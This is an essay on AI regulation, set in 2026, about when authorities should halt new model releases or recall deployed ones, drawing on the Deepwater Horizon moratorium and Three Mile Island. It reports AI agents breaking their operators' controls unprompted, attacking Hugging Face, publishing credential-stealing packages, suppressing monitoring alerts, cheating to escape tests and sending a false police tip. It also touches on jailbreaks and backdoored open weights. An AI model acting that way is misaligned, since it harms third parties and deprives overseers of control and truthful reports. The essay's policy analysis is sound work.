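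Officials should also ask what caused the failure. In October, US agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer notes that the guidance excludes cases in which an attacker directed the model. A better filter may be enough to stop a jailbreak. But if an agent breaks its limits unprompted, it may have a fault in its training. A filter might not fix that fault, and the agent's successor may share it, so the case for delaying the successor's release is stronger.

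A breach of a duty, such as a missed reporting deadline, is usually the simplest trigger to prove because the authority does not have to show that the model is dangerous. The European Commission used this approach against TikTok Lite, relying mainly on a missing risk assessment. But a developer can meet every duty and still release a dangerous model, or file late for a harmless one. A suspension makes sense when the authority needs the missing information to judge the danger, and a fine is enough for other breaches.

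### How a regulator finds out

Regulators can see very little of what happens inside an AI company, so they depend on reports from the developer, its staff, its competitors, outside researchers or the victims. Developers have often been slow to report incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies disclosed many breakouts by their agents weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Several companies had also not searched thoroughly for incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that after the Hugging Face attack, developers quickly identified similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed.

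Reporting duties with both a deadline and a penalty are still rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey that excludes the United States and China, found only three provisions that state both, two of them from the EU. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems and allows 15 days to report in most cases, 10 after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act only requires a report "without undue delay", and the voluntary Code of Practice adds specific deadlines.

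| | SB 53 | California's November 2026 proposal | EU rules for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 48 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 for other harm |
| Urgent deadline | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent | Under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
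| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases | State authorities | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | For the legislature to set | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the Act's reporting duty might easily not have covered the attack. Legislators wrote the Act's definition of a "serious incident" for AI products and never adapted it to the models inside them. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and the Act seems to use "property"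 to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice fill this gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court. The Act also applies most clearly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI's main attacking model was an internal prototype. The AI Office had a better claim to a report because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, was also involved. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply.

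Other incidents show that this problem arises in practice. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI believes the Act's purpose supports a broader reporting duty that covers attacks by models. The Commission could enforce that reading, but a company deciding within hours whether to report needs a rule it can apply without a legal argument.

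The Institute for Law & AI proposes that California require developers to report certain observable events, whether or not harm followed. These include a model circumventing its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack and the theft of unreleased weights. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer must judge whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and public data does not confirm whether OpenAI's prototype passed that threshold.

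A report under SB 53 also contains little that could justify a halt. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which requires a report to include the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use. The Office of Emergency Services cannot require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review reports from developers.

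A company can rarely establish the cause of an incident within the 48 hours California has proposed, so the state should also require a fuller report later, based on preserved logs and an analysis of the cause. The federal guidance already recommends both, but it is voluntary.

A short reporting deadline does not speed up detection, because the period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and informed the police in early October, according to Hoefer. Even if the 48-hour rule had covered such an incident, most of the delay would have been lawful. Detection may also become harder. California's complaint cites OpenAI's finding that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered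 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI would require developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures, so that a company could not avoid reporting by failing to look for incidents.

### Weighing the danger against the cost

Once officials have some evidence, they need to compare the danger with the cost of a halt. In its simplest form, the rule is to suspend when:

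**p × (1 − s) × H > C**

Here p is the chance that, if releases go ahead, the danger causes serious harm during the period the halt would cover. H is that harm in money, and s is the share of it that would happen anyway through other models. C is the cost of the halt, including the benefits users lose. The left side is the harm the halt would prevent on average.

In an invented example, a halt lasts 18 days, about as long as Fable 5 was offline, and costs $20 million a day, so C is $360 million. The feared cyberattack would do $10 billion of damage, but 70% of that would happen anyway through other models. The halt can therefore prevent at most $3 billion of damage, so its expected benefit exceeds its cost only if p is above 12% ($360 million divided by $3 billion).

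The table gives the lowest probability at which the same halt would pay under other assumptions.

| Share of harm that would happen anyway (s) | Harm of $10 billion | Harm of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6% | 0.36% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 0.72% |
| 70% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 36% | 3.6% |
| 97% | Never | 12% |

In the $10 billion case, even certain harm would not justify the halt if other models could do more than about 96% of the damage. If Anthropic's tests of the Fable 5 jailbreak were right, this was probably true of the June order.

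Officials can usually estimate s faster than p, because they can give rival models the same task and compare the results. The comparison should include models that anyone can download. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices, and adapt its strategy as it spreads. Halting a new hosted model would do little against an attacker who used that method. An authority could lower s by halting several models at once, but that would raise C.

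Irreversibility mainly raises H, the size of the harm. People can replace stolen passwords and restore computers from backups, but they cannot undo deaths or withdraw instructions for making a pathogen once the instructions have spread. If the harm is ten times larger, the threshold in the example falls from 12% to 1.2%. No official can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance, so the decision depends mostly on whether the catastrophe is plausible at all. Because assuming a large enough H can justify halting any model, officials should have to describe how the fault would lead to the harm.

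If the danger is the same each day, the length of a halt has little effect on whether it is justified, because a halt twice as long costs twice as much but also prevents about twice as much harm. In the example, suspension is justified while the daily chance of the attack is above roughly 0.67%. In practice, customers may suffer more as a halt continues, while the danger falls as engineers repair the fault, so a halt justified on the first day may not be justified on the fifteenth.

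The formula leaves out the value of what investigators learn, which may prevent harm long after the halt ends. If that knowledge were worth $150 million in the example, the halt would have to prevent only $210 million of immediate damage, and the threshold would fall to 7%. But the authority should count only knowledge that it could not get without a halt. Investigators can study one copy of a model while customers use another, so a suspension may add less knowledge than grounding an aircraft type while the wreckage of the one that crashed is still on the seabed. A suspension adds more if the developer would otherwise have no reason to cooperate.

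The formula also does not account for who gains and who loses. A halt might protect a power company from attack but keep the new model from small businesses that wanted it. The formula treats each decision separately, although companies will remember how officials responded to the last report.

### Weak evidence or specific findings

Early evidence about AI is usually poor, which creates what *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments that respond too early may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. This favours a suspension over a permanent rule, because a mistaken suspension that expires after a few weeks does not entrench anything.

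The case for suspending releases on weak evidence is strongest when waiting could be disastrous. California's 2025 expert report warned of "potentially irreversible harms" and said the cost of inaction could be "extremely high", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The developer also holds most of the evidence. If officials had to prove the danger first, a company could keep releasing models while it investigated slowly. California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigation. No court has ruled on that claim, but a high standard of proof would reward such conduct.

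One argument for requiring specific technical findings is that weak evidence is always available, as Anthropic said of jailbreaks in June. If any jailbreak could justify a suspension, officials could halt whichever company they disliked. With a specific finding, the developer also knows what to repair and a court has something to check. Officials cannot estimate s from a general suspicion, because they need to know what the model did before they can check whether other models do it too.

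The standard of evidence should become stricter the longer a suspension lasts. To suspend a release, officials should have to identify the model, the suspected fault and a plausible route to serious harm, and test whether other available models have the same fault. They could often do this in a day or two, and they should not yet have to show that harm is likely. To continue the suspension for weeks, they should need results that independent testers have reproduced. The initial standard should also be lower when the possible harm is greater. A suspicion too weak to justify suspending a model that might help with fraud could be enough for one that might help to make a pathogen.

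### Whether suspensions discourage reporting

A company that expects a report to stop its next release has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an 18-day halt would cost the developer itself $100 million, and that it thinks a report has a 5% chance of causing one. Reporting then costs it $5 million on average, five times SB 53's maximum fine. In the EU, the maximum fine rises with turnover, so a large company risks a much larger fine by staying silent.

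The evidence so far is mixed on whether fear of a halt keeps AI companies from reporting incidents. Anthropic told the government about the visa applications even though the government had taken the company's best models offline a few months earlier. But by then the Hugging Face attack had made everyone look for such incidents, so concealing one was riskier. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, perhaps because it feared a halt, but uncertainty about the law may explain this just as well.

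Aviation gives clearer evidence that punishment reduces reporting. In 2001, Denmark made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the reporters from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 the year before to more than 900 in the first year. In the United States, NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. Both schemes protect individuals, but neither protects airlines from having their aircraft grounded.

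Car recalls are a closer comparison, because a manufacturer that reports a safety defect has to pay for the repair. General Motors employees knew about faulty ignition switches for about a decade before the company recalled the cars in 2014. A compensation fund linked the fault to 124 deaths, and the safety regulator fined the company $35 million, the maximum at the time. An internal investigation blamed incompetence and poor communication and found no deliberate cover-up, so the case does not prove that fear of a recall kept the company quiet. But it suggests that regulators cannot rely on a reporting duty backed by a modest fine when reporting is expensive.

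The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from some penalties if they report promptly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a report already does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests, but California's Attorney General may still see them. He is now suing OpenAI over its 80 losses of control, a figure the company gave his office. Other developers may conclude that reporting candidly is risky.

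A safe harbour for developers who report problems should limit fines and the use of their reports in lawsuits, but it should not rule out a suspension. Otherwise, a developer could keep a dangerous model from being suspended by reporting it.

Whether companies should have to report near misses is more disputed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that voluntary channels are better for less serious events and that broad mandatory rules may discourage early warnings. A proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* takes a similar approach, requiring reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction. The Institute for Law & AI would also require reports of near misses. Its position fits the events of 2026 better, since the industry's proposal would have let companies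 decide whether to report many control failures. The forum's concern is easier to address if the law sets the threshold for reporting far below the threshold for a suspension.

Legislators can also treat developers that hide incidents more harshly than those that report them. A developer that reported promptly could be allowed to propose a repair before officials ordered a halt, unless the danger was immediate. One that hid a serious incident could face a halt until it handed over the evidence, as well as a fine based on its revenue. This deters concealment only if someone else is likely to reveal the incident. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections in 2025, and California's new report recommends covering them, along with former employees, according to CalMatters.

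## Whether to halt one model, one company or the whole industry

Once officials have enough evidence to order a halt, they must decide how much to stop. An order could cover only the model involved in the incident, every new release by its developer, every model that may share the fault, or every model above some level of ability. The US government faced a similar choice in 2010, after an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. It stopped new deepwater drilling by every company, and a federal judge blocked the order within four weeks.

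### Four scopes for an order

The narrowest order stops one model. It suits a fault that investigators can locate in that model, such as a filter that lets dangerous requests through, and it leaves other developers alone. But the developer's next model may be days from release, and it may share the fault if it had the same training.

Suspending all of a developer's new releases makes sense when the problem lies in how the company works. For example, OpenAI's training methods and its handling of warning signs before the Hugging Face attack were reasons to doubt its next model too. However, this would also block harmless products, such as a transcription tool, and would not cover a rival that trained its models the same way.

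Officials can instead halt every model that shares the suspected cause, whoever built it. If they are right about the cause, this order fits the danger best. But in the first days of an investigation they are often guessing, and if they guess wrong, they halt safe models and let dangerous ones go ahead.

Regulators can halt all models above a capability threshold without first working out what caused a fault. Such a halt is easiest to justify when any model that capable could do great damage and nobody knows which ones have the fault. But it applies to capable models whether or not they are faulty, so a careful developer loses as much as a careless one. It also leaves out weaker models that have the same fault.

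### Why the Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling

The Deepwater Horizon was working on a BP well in almost 5,000 feet of water when it exploded on 20 April 2010. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed from the seabed for almost three months. The well's blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades that should seal a well when the crew loses control of it, apparently failed.

On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended drilling of new deepwater wells in the Gulf and the Pacific for six months. The order stopped work on 33 wells and froze new permits. Wells already producing oil carried on, which made the order more like a suspension of AI releases than a recall.

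Salazar feared that another rig might have the same fault, and he had little capacity to deal with a second spill. He explained almost none of this in the order, a one-page memorandum that relied on a safety report his department had prepared in 30 days.

### The ruling in Hornbeck v. Salazar

Hornbeck Offshore, which runs supply vessels for deepwater rigs, sued on 7 June 2010, and about 40 other companies joined the case. Judge Martin Feldman of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium on 22 June in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*. He applied the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". A judge may not substitute his own judgment for the agency's, but the agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made.

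Feldman could not find that connection. The safety report dealt with one rig and one company and did not analyse the danger from the 33 rigs Salazar had stopped. It described the difficulty of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the moratorium applied from 500 feet, a figure the report never mentioned. Salazar also gave no sign of having considered the obvious alternative of suspending rigs individually until each met the new safety rules.

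Officials had also damaged their own credibility. In the report's summary, they claimed that seven experts chosen by the National Academy of Engineering had reviewed its recommendations. The draft the experts saw proposed halting only exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet, and five of the seven said publicly that they disagreed with a blanket halt.

Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" But David Guest, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, argued in its *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that if a 747 crashed, it would be reasonable to ground the fleet until investigators found the cause. Aviation regulators, however, usually ground a single type of aircraft because every aircraft of that type has the same design. Salazar needed to show that the 33 rigs were alike in ways relevant to safety.

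### The second order

Salazar issued a new order on 12 July that halted essentially the same drilling until 30 November. This time he gave his reasons at length, in the US Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*. Instead of using the 500-foot line, the new order applied to wells that used a blowout preventer on the seabed, or one at the surface on a floating rig. Salazar explained that 500 feet had only been shorthand for this equipment, because rigs in deeper water typically have to float.

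He then gave evidence that the equipment on different rigs might share a fault. Only a few companies made blowout preventers, and they tended to use standardised parts. Stricter tests had also found unexpected problems with the preventers on the two relief wells BP was drilling to stop the leak. Inspectors had found no violations on 27 of the 29 rigs they checked after the explosion, but the Deepwater Horizon had also passed its last inspections, so passing was weak evidence that a rig was safe.

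Salazar's other two reasons applied to every deepwater operator, however well it maintained its rig. The industry had no reliable way to contain a deepwater blowout, and the BP spill was already using most of the available clean-up equipment. BP had claimed in March that it could skim 491,721 barrels of oil a day, but by early July it was averaging fewer than 900.

Salazar also explained why he had rejected narrower measures, such as letting lower-risk drilling resume early if operators met set criteria. He did not think his department knew enough yet to write those criteria.

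Legal Planet's *Interior hits the pause button again* (2010) argued that the new order answered Judge Feldman's main concern and should survive a challenge. Feldman was more sceptical. The department cited 618 new documents, but he said that material available before the first order had anticipated nearly every statement in the second. If so, Salazar could have written a much stronger order in May. No court ever ruled on the second order's legality, because Salazar lifted it on 12 October.

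Hornbeck still wanted its legal costs and argued that the department had defied the injunction. Feldman agreed in February 2011, finding that the government's steps after the injunction showed "defiance" (JURIST, *Federal judge finds US government in contempt for drilling moratorium*, 2011). He later awarded the companies about $530,000.

An appeals court reversed the contempt finding by two votes to one. Judge Southwick (2013), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, wrote that Feldman had faulted the department only for failing to justify the first halt. The injunction did not forbid a new moratorium, even an identical one. Southwick added that it would have been "a very different case" if Feldman had ruled that the department had no power to order a six-month halt, but Feldman never decided that question. Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented, warning that the decision might encourage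 people to find creative ways around court orders. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2013, according to SCOTUSblog's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Jewell* (2013).

A regulator with clear legal authority can therefore replace a badly explained halt with a better explained one within weeks. Winning in court may change very little for the companies. Drilling had not restarted when Salazar issued his second order.

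### What the drilling halt cost

Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana said the deepwater drilling moratorium had created "a second economic disaster", according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, part of the national commission's account of the spill. Estimates of the damage varied widely. The Interior Department at first thought the region might temporarily lose 23,000 jobs. The economist Joseph Mason predicted a loss of 19,536 jobs and $5 billion in economic activity, according to *New Study* (Van Ryan, 2010), written for the oil industry's trade association. *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), which federal officials published in September, estimated a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000 jobs and a $1.8 billion fall in spending by drilling operators.

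The officials had learned from rig operators that most had kept their crews, whereas earlier studies assumed that operators would dismiss everyone. The officials also assumed that a temporary fall in spending eliminates fewer jobs elsewhere than a lasting one. They therefore used only 40 to 60% of the usual multiplier, the figure economists use to convert lost spending into lost jobs across the economy. Knowledge Problem's *Estimating job losses due to the deepwater drilling moratorium* points out that without this adjustment their estimate would have been close to 20,000 lost jobs. The Heritage Foundation's *Gulf Job-Losses Hocus-Pocus* objected that the administration had used the full multiplier to count the jobs created by its own stimulus programme. That is a fair complaint about consistency, but it does not show which multiplier was right.

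Employment data did not settle the argument. In the five Louisiana parishes that depended most on drilling, employment rose by 0.7% between April and July, but the clean-up was also creating jobs and BP was spending heavily on the recovery (WBUR, 2010). Many companies used the halt to repair their rigs, or kept skilled workers because they expected drilling to resume. A halt on AI releases would probably also cost less if developers and their customers knew when it was likely to end.

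### The record a regulator would need for AI

A US agency that suspended AI releases under an ordinary statute would probably face the test that Salazar failed in June 2010. But Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the Commerce Department had less need to explain its order to Anthropic.

To pass the test, an agency should identify the component or practice it suspects and show that the other models have it or fail in the same way. The order should then cover the models with that feature. A threshold based on training compute is open to the same objection as Salazar's 500-foot cutoff. It may roughly pick out the right models, but the agency must still explain why models above the line are more dangerous than those below it.

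The agency should also explain why it cannot test each model and halt only those that fail. Halting models without such tests is harder to justify for AI than it was for drilling. Marcia McNutt, the director of the US Geological Survey, wrote that before the relief wells nobody had tested a blowout preventer's "dead man switch" at sea, because doing so meant cutting all power to the rig. Her memo appears in a list of evidence the government filed in court, the US Department of the Interior's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010). Testing a copy of an AI model is much easier, as Anthropic's comparison of eight models in June showed. An authority might reasonably halt several suspect models for the few days such tests take, but it would need a new reason to keep holding back those that passed.

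### When AI models share a cause

Shared architecture is usually weak evidence of a common fault. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017, so a halt on that basis would cover almost the entire industry. The evidence is stronger if investigators link the fault to a particular design feature and reproduce it in several models that have that feature.

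The case for halting several companies' models at once is clearest when the models are built from the same weights. Many companies adapt an openly published model for their own products. If somebody has planted a hidden instruction in the original, the adapted versions may well contain it too, and an authority could reasonably halt all of them until their developers have checked for it.

Training methods are harder to assess. Other developers also reward their agents for high scores on tasks, and after the Hugging Face attack several found similar incidents in their own records. Similarly, tests on BP's relief wells showed that the failure on the Deepwater Horizon might not be unique. But similar incidents can have different causes. An agent may escape from a test because it has learned to cheat, or because an engineer left a connection open. An engineer's mistake is no reason to delay another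 company's model. Developers also keep many details of their training secret, so an authority would need the power to demand them before it could tell which models to include in a suspension.

A jailbreak written for one company's model can work on another's, even when their safeguards differ. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues created strings of text that jailbroke openly available models, then tried them on commercial ones. The strings usually worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but hardly ever on Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows why officials should test an attack on each rival model before assuming it works. The case for a wider halt is stronger if several companies use the same filter, because an attack that defeats it may work on all their products.

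Several developers may rely on the same outside firm to test their models for dangerous abilities. If the firm's test turns out to be defective, the models that passed it may still be safe, but their developers have lost some of the evidence for that. It would be reasonable to delay their releases briefly while someone repeats the test properly. If the firm's test environment let agents reach the internet, officials should stop testing there but would not need to halt releases.

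Salazar's argument about clean-up equipment suggests a reason to halt models that share no fault. If one AI-driven attack has occupied the people who repair hospital and power networks, a second could do unusual damage, whichever company's model caused it. The official who wanted Anthropic's models held back until the government had better defences made a similar argument. That argument would apply equally to any rival model with the same hacking abilities, so it could not by itself justify stopping only one company.

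Halting rival models is arbitrary if the authority ignores a difference that affects the danger, such as a fault in one company's own filter or a rival model's lack of tools for acting on the internet. Amazon's finding concerned Anthropic's safeguards, so it gave officials no reason to think OpenAI's were broken. Anthropic replied that GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws, but that ability would not make GPT-5.5 defective.

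### The advantage to competitors

When an authority halts one developer, some of that developer's customers switch to competitors. A business that has adapted its software to another model may not return when the order ends, so the developer can lose much more than its revenue during the halt. This loss falls on the company whose fault became known, though another company's fault may be worse.

A company that finds a weakness in a competitor's model ordinarily has good reason to tell the competitor. But if a report to the government might take the model off the market, the company has an incentive to go to the government first and to exaggerate. Officials still need such warnings, but they should reproduce the finding and give the developer time to respond, even if only a few hours.

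An industry-wide halt also favours some companies over others. A developer that released its best model the week before can keep selling it while a rival with a better one waits. Large technology companies can rely on other income for months, whereas a start-up with a single unreleased product may run out of money. Federal officials expected the drilling moratorium to hurt smaller businesses most.

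Halting the whole industry would also weaken each developer's incentive to be careful, because its releases would stop whenever a competitor made a serious mistake. If the evidence points to only one company, officials should limit the competitive damage by keeping the order short rather than extending it to rivals for the sake of fairness.

### Foreign developers, foreign users and published weights

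A government has the most control over developers based in its own country. It can forbid them to release a model anywhere, and its orders can affect users around the world, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

A government can usually restrict access to a foreign developer's model only in its own market. It can prohibit sales, tell domestic cloud companies to stop offering the model, or have internet providers block the service. Some people would get around a block with software that hides their location, but hospitals and banks are unlikely to rely on a product that is illegal where they operate.

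An order banning the use of an AI model in the United States can protect people there who would otherwise use it themselves, for example if it gives dangerous medical advice. It does much less against attacks from abroad, because a criminal in another country could still use the model to break into an American hospital's computers.

Openly published weights weaken a national order further. Officials can stop domestic companies from hosting the model or selling products based on it, but existing copies will keep working. Perez proposes an emergency power to interrupt AI systems at the infrastructure level. An authority with that power could cut off someone running a dangerous model on rented servers, but not someone running it on their own machines in another country.

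### Whether a halt moves releases elsewhere

Critics of a one-country halt can argue that it only moves releases and customers abroad. If American developers have to wait, their customers may switch to Chinese models, and the US government will have less influence over how safe those models are.

Feldman similarly predicted that drilling rigs would leave for other parts of the world. By mid-September, more than three months after the first order, almost all the deepwater rigs were still in the Gulf. AI customers can switch models faster than oil rigs can move, since a programmer can sometimes replace one model with another in an afternoon. But developing a competitive frontier model takes much longer, so a halt of a few weeks would probably shift customers more than development.

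If customers switch to a foreign model without the fault, they are safer and the halt has worked, but if that model has the same fault or the same dangerous ability, the halt prevents much less harm. The objection that customers will switch to foreign models was therefore strong in June if, as Anthropic reported, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5. It would be weaker if the suspended model were far ahead of every foreign one.

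A government can also share its evidence with other countries, whose regulators may want to keep a faulty model out of their own markets. They could do this under existing laws, without an international agreement to slow AI development. The US government kept its evidence about Fable 5 private, so foreign regulators had no official findings to test their own developers' models against.

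## What happens to AI systems already in use

An authority that halts new releases must still decide whether people may keep using existing models. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Interior Secretary Salazar halted the drilling of new deepwater wells but let producing wells keep operating. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department did almost the reverse when it forced two released models offline but did not formally ban new releases.

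A halt on releases keeps a possible fault from reaching more people, but it does nothing for people already using a faulty system. A recall protects them but takes away something they rely on. The two orders need separate justifications, and evidence that supports one may be too weak for the other.

### Whether to leave a released model running

After millions of people have used a model for six months, its developer knows which jailbreaks work on it, what mistakes it makes and what customers do with it. For a new model, the developer has only test results, which can be misleading.

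People also lose more when a tool they use is withdrawn than when a new one is delayed, as happened to the customers cut off from Fable 5. In the earlier invented example, a halt was justified if the chance of an attack was above 12%. If withdrawing a model already in use did three times as much harm per day as that halt, the chance would have to be above 36%. But attackers can use a released model too, so a recall may also prevent more harm, and sooner.

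The main argument for a recall is that the suspected fault may be in a system people already use. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, had been in public use for 11 days when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Suspending OpenAI's next releases would have left that model in use.

A released model's safety record can also become out of date. Developers and users keep finding ways to make released models more capable, as O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out in *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In one of their scenarios, a company doesn't change a model that has been safe for a long time, but raises the number of requests customers may send per hour. That makes long-running AI agents practical for the first time, and somebody uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government.

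Freezing releases can also keep a worse model in service. If version 2 resists a jailbreak that works on version 1, suspending the release of version 2 gives attackers more time to exploit version 1. In 1982, the economist Howard Gruenspecht described a similar effect in cars, where strict emission rules for new models lead some people to keep their older, dirtier cars for longer.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

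US nuclear regulators had to make both choices in 1979. On 28 March, a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The control panel readings were confusing, and the operators cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Three Mile Island*, a short history by the agency, reports that about half the core melted but very little radioactivity got out.

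After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stopped granting operating licences to plants that were waiting to start. This "licensing pause" ended in February 1980 for fuel loading and low-power testing. In August 1980 the NRC issued its first full-power licence since the accident, to North Anna Unit 2 in Virginia. None of the reactors still licensed in 2024 received its full-power licence in 1979, according to the NRC's list.

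Most of the roughly 70 reactors already in service kept running. At North Anna, Unit 1 had held a full-power licence since 1978 and could operate throughout the pause, while the nearly identical Unit 2 had to wait. That difference is hard to defend on safety grounds alone, because a serious accident at either unit would have been about equally bad.

There were practical reasons for it, though. Closing Unit 1 would have removed electricity that people were already using. Engineers can modify a plant more easily before it starts, because its parts are not yet radioactive. The NRC was also short of staff. In a 1979 letter, it described a "realignment of our own resources and priorities" to deal with the accident, and the pause meant fewer people had to work on new licences. A halt would save an AI authority less staff time unless it reviewed releases itself, but could free a developer's engineers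 to look for the fault.

The NRC was much stricter with reactors like the damaged one. Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors at Three Mile Island, and in June the NRC (1979) listed nine operational units from the company, including those two. Between 7 and 17 May, the NRC ordered all plants of similar design to shut down or stay shut until their operators had made immediate improvements in how the plants coped with sudden disturbances. At Arkansas Nuclear One, the orders applied to Unit 1, a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, but not to Unit 2, which another company had designed.

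The NRC singled out this design because its steam generators held relatively little water, so the reactor responded quickly when the water supply failed and operators had less time to act. The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling before they found the leak. The NRC concedes that similar malfunctions had happened at other plants and that nobody had put the information together. The agency therefore had a likely mechanism and a second case, the kind of evidence that Salazar's first drilling order lacked.

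Some critics wanted the NRC to close every nuclear plant in the country. Time's *Nixing Nukes* reports the counterargument that most plants had fairly good safety records and that losing a lot of generating capacity was risky just before summer, when demand for electricity soars. Even the narrower order worried utilities. The NRC's letter records a telegram from the president of Mississippi Power and Light about the order's effect on the summer reserve. But the shutdowns could be short. On 27 June, 51 days after the earliest of the May orders, the NRC told the operator of Rancho Seco, near Sacramento, that the plant could resume operating.

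The NRC treated Unit 1 at Three Mile Island very differently from Rancho Seco, although both shared a design with the reactor that had the accident. Unit 1 was undamaged and had been shut for refuelling at the time, yet the NRC did not let it restart until 1985. Unlike Rancho Seco, it had the same operating company as the damaged reactor, and the NRC had doubts about that company's competence. An AI authority could likewise treat the developer responsible for an incident more strictly than others whose models have the same fault.

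Regulators can also close existing nuclear plants without pausing new ones. On 13 March 1979, two weeks before the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered five operating plants to shut because engineers had designed their pipes with a computer program that miscalculated the stress from earthquakes. A pause in new licences would not have fixed the fault, since it was in plants already running.

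The comparison with nuclear reactors is limited because every copy of an AI model is identical, while two reactors of the same design still differ in their parts, upkeep and crews. A fault introduced in training is therefore present in every copy, but a developer that hosts its own model can repair them all in an afternoon, which is impossible with reactors.

### Measures short of a recall

An authority can often reduce the danger without withdrawing the whole system. O'Brien, Ee and Williams call such measures "deployment corrections" and group them by what they restrict.

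The mildest measures restrict particular users. A developer can block people who have misused the model, or limit access to a list of trusted customers. It can also limit everyone's use by capping the number of requests, users or products built on the model. Caps can slow a campaign that depends on sending millions of messages, but they won't stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

Other corrections weaken the model itself. The developer can filter the model's answers, reduce how much text it can process at once, or stop customers from retraining it. The developer can also prevent the model from setting its own sub-goals, browsing the web or operating other software. It can prohibit high-stakes uses too, but then it has to know who its customers are and what they are doing.

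The last group contains fully withdrawing the model from the market, cutting the power, and destroying the model. O'Brien and colleagues also list a ban on the model's return until independent reviewers approve it.

Developers can combine these measures. After the Hugging Face attack, an authority could have asked OpenAI to cut off internet tools for unsupervised agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. People who used the model to draft letters would hardly have noticed. Officials could have limited Fable 5 to known customers while Anthropic repaired the filter.

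Corrections need preparation, however. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) explains that a developer also has to set thresholds for using them and continuously log and monitor the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that some corrections should start automatically, because a failure may spread faster than people can meet to discuss it. Staff should also be able to start them manually in case the automatic system misses the problem.

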